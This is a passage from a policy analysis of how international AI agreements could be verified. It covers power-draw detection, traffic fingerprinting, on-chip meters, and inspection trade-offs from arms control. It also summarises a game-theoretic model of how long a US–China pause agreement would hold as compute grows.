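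The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. When run continuously over a day of recordings, it detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips.

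The experiment also used a tiny model on a single chip, while a frontier run uses thousands of chips together. The operator has to record all the permitted work honestly, so inspectors must watch while the recording is made. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an innocent mistake.

A single meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) modeled one and found that it could detect training in which the chips work in step, but other loads with a similar rhythm also triggered it. A companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), uses power readings to calculate the most computing an operator could have hidden. According to Kimpson, that limit falls sharply if inspectors can also rerun the declared work.

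Rerunning work need not expose it to the inspectors. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for every cable that connects a data center to the outside world:

1. The device computes a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
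2. The operator keeps the messages themselves.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator must deliver the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility reruns the work and reports whether the results match.

If the operator has falsified a fraction p of the records and inspectors check k of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

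If one record in a thousand is false, inspectors who check 3,200 records at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. A small sample can therefore give them strong evidence, however much traffic the data center handles.

No one has built this design yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design would make it very hard to send the results of secret work out of the building through the monitored cables, but it would not stop the work itself, so guards would still have to watch the doors. Getting a rerun to match the original exactly is also unsolved.

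The most thorough method would be to build the check into the chip. An on-chip meter would count operations and report the total, and a licensing circuit could stop the chip when the count exceeded its allowance. In one design, the security circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia's engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that proper meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips with them would take another four years to become widespread.

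Nvidia's chips also have a security feature that can sign a statement about the software they run. As of Ansari's review in April, it did not work across many chips at once, as it would have to for a frontier training run. Ansari doesn't think governments should wait for tamper-proof hardware. Few countries could attack thousands of chips one by one, so a seal that shows tampering would often be enough, as it is in nuclear inspection.

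Even a perfect method for distinguishing AI training from other computing would leave a large gap in verification. If AI systems do AI research, a data center that appears to be answering ordinary requests may be using a model to design the next one. Inspectors would then need to know what the model was working on, and Ansari found that researchers have hardly begun to develop ways to check this.

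### Checking limits on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with the research ban in MIRI's treaty, or at least to make cheating less likely. Scher works for MIRI but acknowledges that this would be hard. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that used less than eight H100s' worth of computing. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

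Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually want to test its ideas on a big cluster. If inspectors review the code of every training run on the monitored clusters, they can look for methods that nobody has published or declared. This would keep the results of secret research off the largest machines, though it would not stop the research itself.

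Researchers are easier to monitor than small computing clusters. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter. He expects a legal ban to cut the total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find projects that continued in secret. Governments could copy the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. They could also promise asylum to a whistleblower's family, which would probably matter more to a Chinese engineer than the money.

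Full-time auditors could work inside the laboratories of companies that declare themselves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. These inspectors work for the regulator, so they don't have the conflict of interest that critics see in Amodei's embedded evaluators. An AI system could also check all of a company's code and report to the auditors only whether it had found a violation, if both sides trusted the system.

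An agreement might also give international inspectors the right to search a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request such a search of another member, which cannot refuse, but no country has ever requested one. The right may still deter some violations, but a power that governments have been unwilling to use is hard to rely on.

Scher's list depends heavily on research needing people. If AI systems take over the research, a secret project may need only chips, electricity and a few loyal staff, so few people could report it. If that shift has begun, as Amodei believes, the methods that are ready today may be becoming less useful faster than the technical ones are being developed. Scher is also unsure how easy it would be to verify limits on research.

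### How much inspection a country will accept

An inspection that can detect cheating may also reveal much else about the inspected country. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must learn enough to reassure their own government, but not so much that it could use the information to attack or outcompete the inspected country.

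Their mathematical model has one country that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first country keeps its promise if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war. G is what a cheating country gains by succeeding rather than being caught, and k is the cost of trying. If S is 1, G is 5 and k is 0.1, monitoring has to catch at least 33% of attempts when λ is 0.1 and at least 88% when λ is 0.2. A technology that a country can develop quickly therefore needs much closer inspection, and frontier AI seems to be one.

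Inspection can also reveal so much that the monitoring country would do better to break the deal and exploit what it learned. If deterring cheating requires that much inspection, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the inspectors would reveal how his bodyguards protected him. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

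The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s avoided the problem because spies could see a battleship under construction, so nobody had to let inspectors in. In the 1980s the United States at first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realized it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The treaty of 1987 allowed more limited inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the details of other missiles.

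In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies and concluded that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military AI looks much like civilian AI, so inspectors would have to look closely to tell them apart, but armies and companies use AI for so many things that such an inspection would reveal a great deal. They suggest that governments regulate how countries use AI instead of what they possess.

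Their argument is strongest against a ban on military uses. A limit on training compute would apply to every large run, civilian or military, so inspectors would not need to tell the two apart. But inspections could still expose secrets, and in one respect this danger is greater than it was for missiles, because a spy could steal the model itself.

The technical replies work like the sensor at the missile factory. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, inspectors receive hashes, from which they cannot recover the original data. An optical splitter divides the beam of light in the cable, so the operator can read everything that goes to the inspectors and check that nothing else is leaking. Neither government has to trust a processor made by the other.

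A neutral agency could also do the inspecting and report only whether the country had complied. Both sides would have to believe that the agency was impartial and free of spies. Coe and Vaynman note that American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection agency in Iraq, which the Chinese government will surely remember.

These replies reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy in a known data center. They help much less with finding hidden ones, because inspectors may have to enter military bases that turn out to contain no AI chips. Politics matters as well as engineering. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make governments willing to risk intensive inspections of a rival they expect to deceive them.

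### What is ready and what is not

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six "layers" of verification: features inside chips, network taps, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself, at least for projects that use thousands of chips for months. If six independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 98% of the time. But the layers may not be fully independent in practice, because a government that can keep its engineers silent weakens both the whistleblower programs and the interviews.

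Baker and colleagues warn that determined cheats could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The table shows how far some of the main methods had come by December 2026.

| Method | Readiness | Cost or time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite search | Usable now | No consent needed | Sites below about 10 megawatts |
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Many staff, and some loss of secrecy | Cannot see what a chip is calculating |
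| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Little preparation | Small or very loyal teams |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Few factories to cover | Chips sold before it opened |
| Location checks | Near-term | Under $1 million for the servers | Chips missing from the register |
| Power sensors | Laboratory tests | No published cost at full scale | False alarms across thousands of chips |
| Traffic fingerprints | Design only | A few months of engineering for a demonstration | Work whose results stay inside |
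| On-chip meters | Needs research | Five and a half to eight years | Chips already in use |

Ansari's main finding is that the methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. They also depend on a few companies still making nearly all advanced chips, since governments could hardly impose meters on dozens of manufacturers. Ansari suggests this concentration might weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. If serious work on meters had begun this year, they would have become widespread between late 2031 and 2034, which leaves little or no margin.

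An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to use the cruder methods. The United States and China could verify that very large known data centers were switched off, or that few new chips were leaving the factories. They could not yet verify, without exposing secrets, that a working data center was following detailed rules about training. A halt is easier to check than the gradual pacing that more people support, but it is much harder to get governments to accept.

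The two governments could improve verification without agreeing to any limit. They could test sensors and traffic devices at a data center that does no secret work, let each other's engineers try to defeat them, and publish the error rates. Several of the devices are cheap enough for a company or a university to build first.

### Why published weights are the hardest to check

A breach of a ban on publishing weights should be easy to detect, because anyone can see a model that is available for download. But inspectors would detect it too late to stop it, whereas they can shut down a secret data center once they find it. If the upload was anonymous, the parties would also argue about who was responsible.

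To be useful, the check therefore has to come before release, when testers measure what the model can do. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, so the parties would have to set the permitted level of ability well below the level they fear.

Limits on the use of weights that are already public are even harder to check. Kimi K3 needs as few as 12 chips, so Koopmanschap and Barten's shipping container, which is too small for satellites to pick out, could hold several copies. Inspectors can watch the cloud companies that host such models, but a private user has no reason to declare a machine that nobody knows about.

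Open-weight models also make the other checks harder. Once such a model can do AI research, a secret project no longer needs to recruit many scientists, any of whom might reveal it. It can download the model and run as many copies as its chips allow.

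## Estimating how long a pause agreement would hold

A pause may get harder to keep the longer it lasts. If both countries go on installing chips, a country that cheats can advance faster each month, and the other has less time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model to estimate the timing of this problem. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers the model as a test for agreements such as Plan A, which includes a five-year pause.

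Many of the inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals AI Futures Project wrote in about a week. These inputs are forecasters' judgments, and Gan calls them illustrative, so the way the model works deserves more trust than its exact estimates in months.

### How a follower catches up

The model has a leader and a follower. Capability runs from 0, where AI can do all machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind, and its progress each month is

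a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B),

where F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The first part is the follower's own research:

- a is the speed of that research at the outset.
- e^(γt) is the growth in research capacity after t months. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year.
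- φ(F_B)/φ(0) is the help researchers get from their own AI, which increases tenfold between 0 and 1.

The second part is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader. Diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and Gan sets δ at 10.6%.

Diffusion fades as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the leader halts, a follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up. If its research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

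ln(1 + u) / δ,

where u is diffusion divided by own research at the moment the leader halts.

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model, based on AI Futures Project's guess that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose a and δ to match it, which implies that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. Nobody has measured that share, and the implied value depends heavily on the lag. In the constant-speed version, a 12-month catch-up implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have lagged by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average.

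### When one country slows down alone

In the model, a leader that pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If it pauses any longer, the follower overtakes it.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead by using only about 0.86% of its compute to improve its models, because a follower that catches up has nothing left to copy and its own research is slow. But the leader would then have almost no time to react to a surprise. ChinaTalk also expects that the United States would keep its lead even if its labs gave up a large share of their compute, partly because each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last.

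The AI Futures Project proposes several rules for American companies. One would reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and safety research. Another would bar them from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. The group prefers a ceiling on risk, for example a 1% chance of catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. Gan tested versions of all three rules against a follower that keeps racing.

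| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if each program stays dangerous until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The last two rules make the leader's own program safer. With no follower, they would cut its risk from 75% to 68% and 65%, respectively. With a racing follower, they raise global risk because they slow the leader mostly late in the period, when models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, with equally strong models but less safety research. The delay comes late because a ceiling fixes the risk and lets the delay vary, as Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains. Minimum compute shares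 instead spread the delay over the whole period.

AI Futures Project prefers delaying later in AI development, when more capable AI could help with safety research. That is a good reason if rivals also slow down. But the group acknowledges that spending more time at lower capability levels may be better when rivals can easily steal or distill models.

Gan's result also depends on the assumption, used in the first column, that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both, perhaps by stopping the other's program. Without this assumption, neither rule raises the risk, as the second column shows. A regulator should therefore not reject risk ceilings because of this model alone.

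### What each side gains from an agreement

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays fixed, so they can pause for longer. A joint 24-month pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe under the first assumption but 79% under the second.

To find out whether governments would keep such a pause, Gan switches to a two-country game with made-up values. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, and they expect to split that control evenly unless one gets ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

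| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries do better by pausing together than by racing, and each gains 1.5. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race.

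Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers cheating in time will restart its own program, and the cheat then gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 32%. If monitoring would discover a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, and the rival has w months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is

1 − e^(−mw).

This reaches 32% when m × w is 0.383. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country, so deterrence costs each one 27 × 0.383 / w, or about 10.3/w. A country would do better to race if this cost exceeded the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so the agreement works only if w is at least 6.89 months.

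A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unattractive on average, but it is a low standard, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. If a government insisted on a 50% chance, monitoring would cost 1.56 even with a 12-month window, slightly more than the pause is worth. Governments would probably want better odds than that, so monitoring would have to be much cheaper than Gan assumes.

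Even when an agreement can work, two governments that each expect the other to race will still race.

### How the response window shrinks

The response window, w in the formula, is the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. When the follower cheats, Gan takes w to be the time the follower needs to catch the paused leader, minus any delay before the leader restarts.

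During the pause both countries' models stay as they are, but their compute keeps growing. A follower that starts cheating in the second year has more chips than one that starts on the first day, so it catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
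| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on at least one country would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The gap between the countries' models is still the same as on the first day, so comparing the models would give no warning.

A treaty therefore needs inspections that detect cheating faster as the pause goes on. Detecting it within ten months is soon enough at the start, but a follower that begins cheating at month 12 will have caught up before inspectors taking that long find out.

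### What lengthens or shortens the agreement

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
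| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never starts |

In the main example, the follower does half as much to make its models safe as the leader does. If it matched the leader, a 36-month joint pause would carry about a third less risk. Pausing would then be worth more to both countries, and they would be willing to pay for more monitoring.

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement does not break down at month 31.8, because too little of a 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

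A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At half the cost, though, the agreement would need a window of only 3.45 months, so it could start.

If the two countries' models are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. Gan then has to assume how large a lead would be decisive. If the threshold is 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4; if it is six months, the agreement never starts. This result gives more support to Amodei's wish to negotiate from a large lead than the nuclear history does.

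### How access control affects the agreement

Anything that slows the follower's catch-up gives the leader more time to respond. Chip controls slow the follower's own research, and measures against distillation and theft reduce diffusion. If the follower is six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up, a 10% cut in either its own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time.

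Gan calculated the catch-up times for three larger cuts. The last column shows how long the agreement would hold with each cut, found by putting the cut into the equation for the follower's progress and leaving everything else unchanged.

| Restriction on the follower | Catch-up time at the start, in months | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | About 23 |
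| Own research slowed by a quarter | 13.5 | About 24 |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 | About 27, when the scheduled restart is close enough to protect the leader |

A country can impose these restrictions before it has an agreement, and they make a later agreement last longer. This order is the opposite of the one in the agreement-first claim.

Slower growth in the follower's compute hardly matters on the first day, but its effect increases every month. In a pause longer than 36 months, it would keep the agreement working until about month 42. A continuing limit on new chips therefore matters more to a long agreement than its effect on the first day suggests. Rewarding China with chips for signing shortens the deal unless inspectors can see how China uses them.

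But restrictions could also end the agreement sooner. The main example assumes that each country would get half the control after an open race. If chip controls raised the leader's expected share to 55%, the follower would gain less from pausing and find cheating more tempting, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. If the same controls also slowed the follower's research by a quarter, the agreement would last about five months longer, until about month 15.8, which is still three months less than with no controls. Gan treats the two effects separately, so the model cannot predict which would be larger.

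The follower also needs time to respond if the leader cheats. Gan fixes this response time at 12 months, although the leader's compute is growing too. If the leader's secret program also gets faster, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4. In that case, limiting new chips in both countries would help, but restricting the follower alone would not, because it is the follower that is running out of time to respond.

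### What would change the results

Gan's dates barely change if AI develops half as fast. If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to go from 0 to 1, the agreement lasts until month 19.1. Other assumptions affect the dates much more.

Gan assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival's models overtake its own. If all that matters is who reaches level 1 first, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating, and its catch-up time no longer limits the agreement. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the whole 36 months, the follower slows down after overtaking the leader because it can no longer copy. The leader still reaches level 1 first, at month 39.6.

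Greater fear of AI does not always make a pause easier to keep. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, half what the rest of the model implies. If governments believed the chance was 80%, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement could then last until month 10.4. If full-speed development by the leader alone carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, pausing would be worth so little that the agreement would fail almost at once.

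Gan's inputs imply that the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that China had about a third as many AI chips at the end of 2025, though weaker ones. CSIS also argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one lab. If the follower had a seventh of the leader's research compute, its own research would run at about 38% of the leader's speed in the model, instead of 13%. In Gan's nearest examples, at 27% and 42%, the agreement lasts until months 8.0 and 2.5. This is probably the best reason to think that the estimate of month 18.9 is too late.

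There is also good reason to think Gan's estimate is too early. Gan assumes the follower's secret program runs at full speed, as if inspectors had found none of its chips. If they had found 98.5%, as Plan A assumes, the program would have only the remaining 1.5%, and its own research would run at about 12% of the usual speed. In the constant-speed formula, the catch-up time would increase from 12 months to about 26, even if the follower kept learning from the leader as before.

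Gan counts only resources in the cost of monitoring and leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If the secrets were worth as much to a country as the resources, the cost would double and no agreement could start. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

Gan's pause starts at level 0, while Plan A would pause near level 1, where AI speeds up research much more. *AI breakout time*, an essay on how to enforce a pause, argues that a cheater needs less time to make a dangerous advance when countries pause at a higher level. Plan A's five-year pause could therefore be harder to protect than Gan's three-year one.

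The window shrinks only because both countries keep adding chips. If an agreement stopped compute growth, the window would stay at about 12 months, and the agreement would have no expiry date in the model. Plan A lets compute grow, but its mutual threat to destroy compute would remove much of the advantage of cheating if someone discovered it in time.
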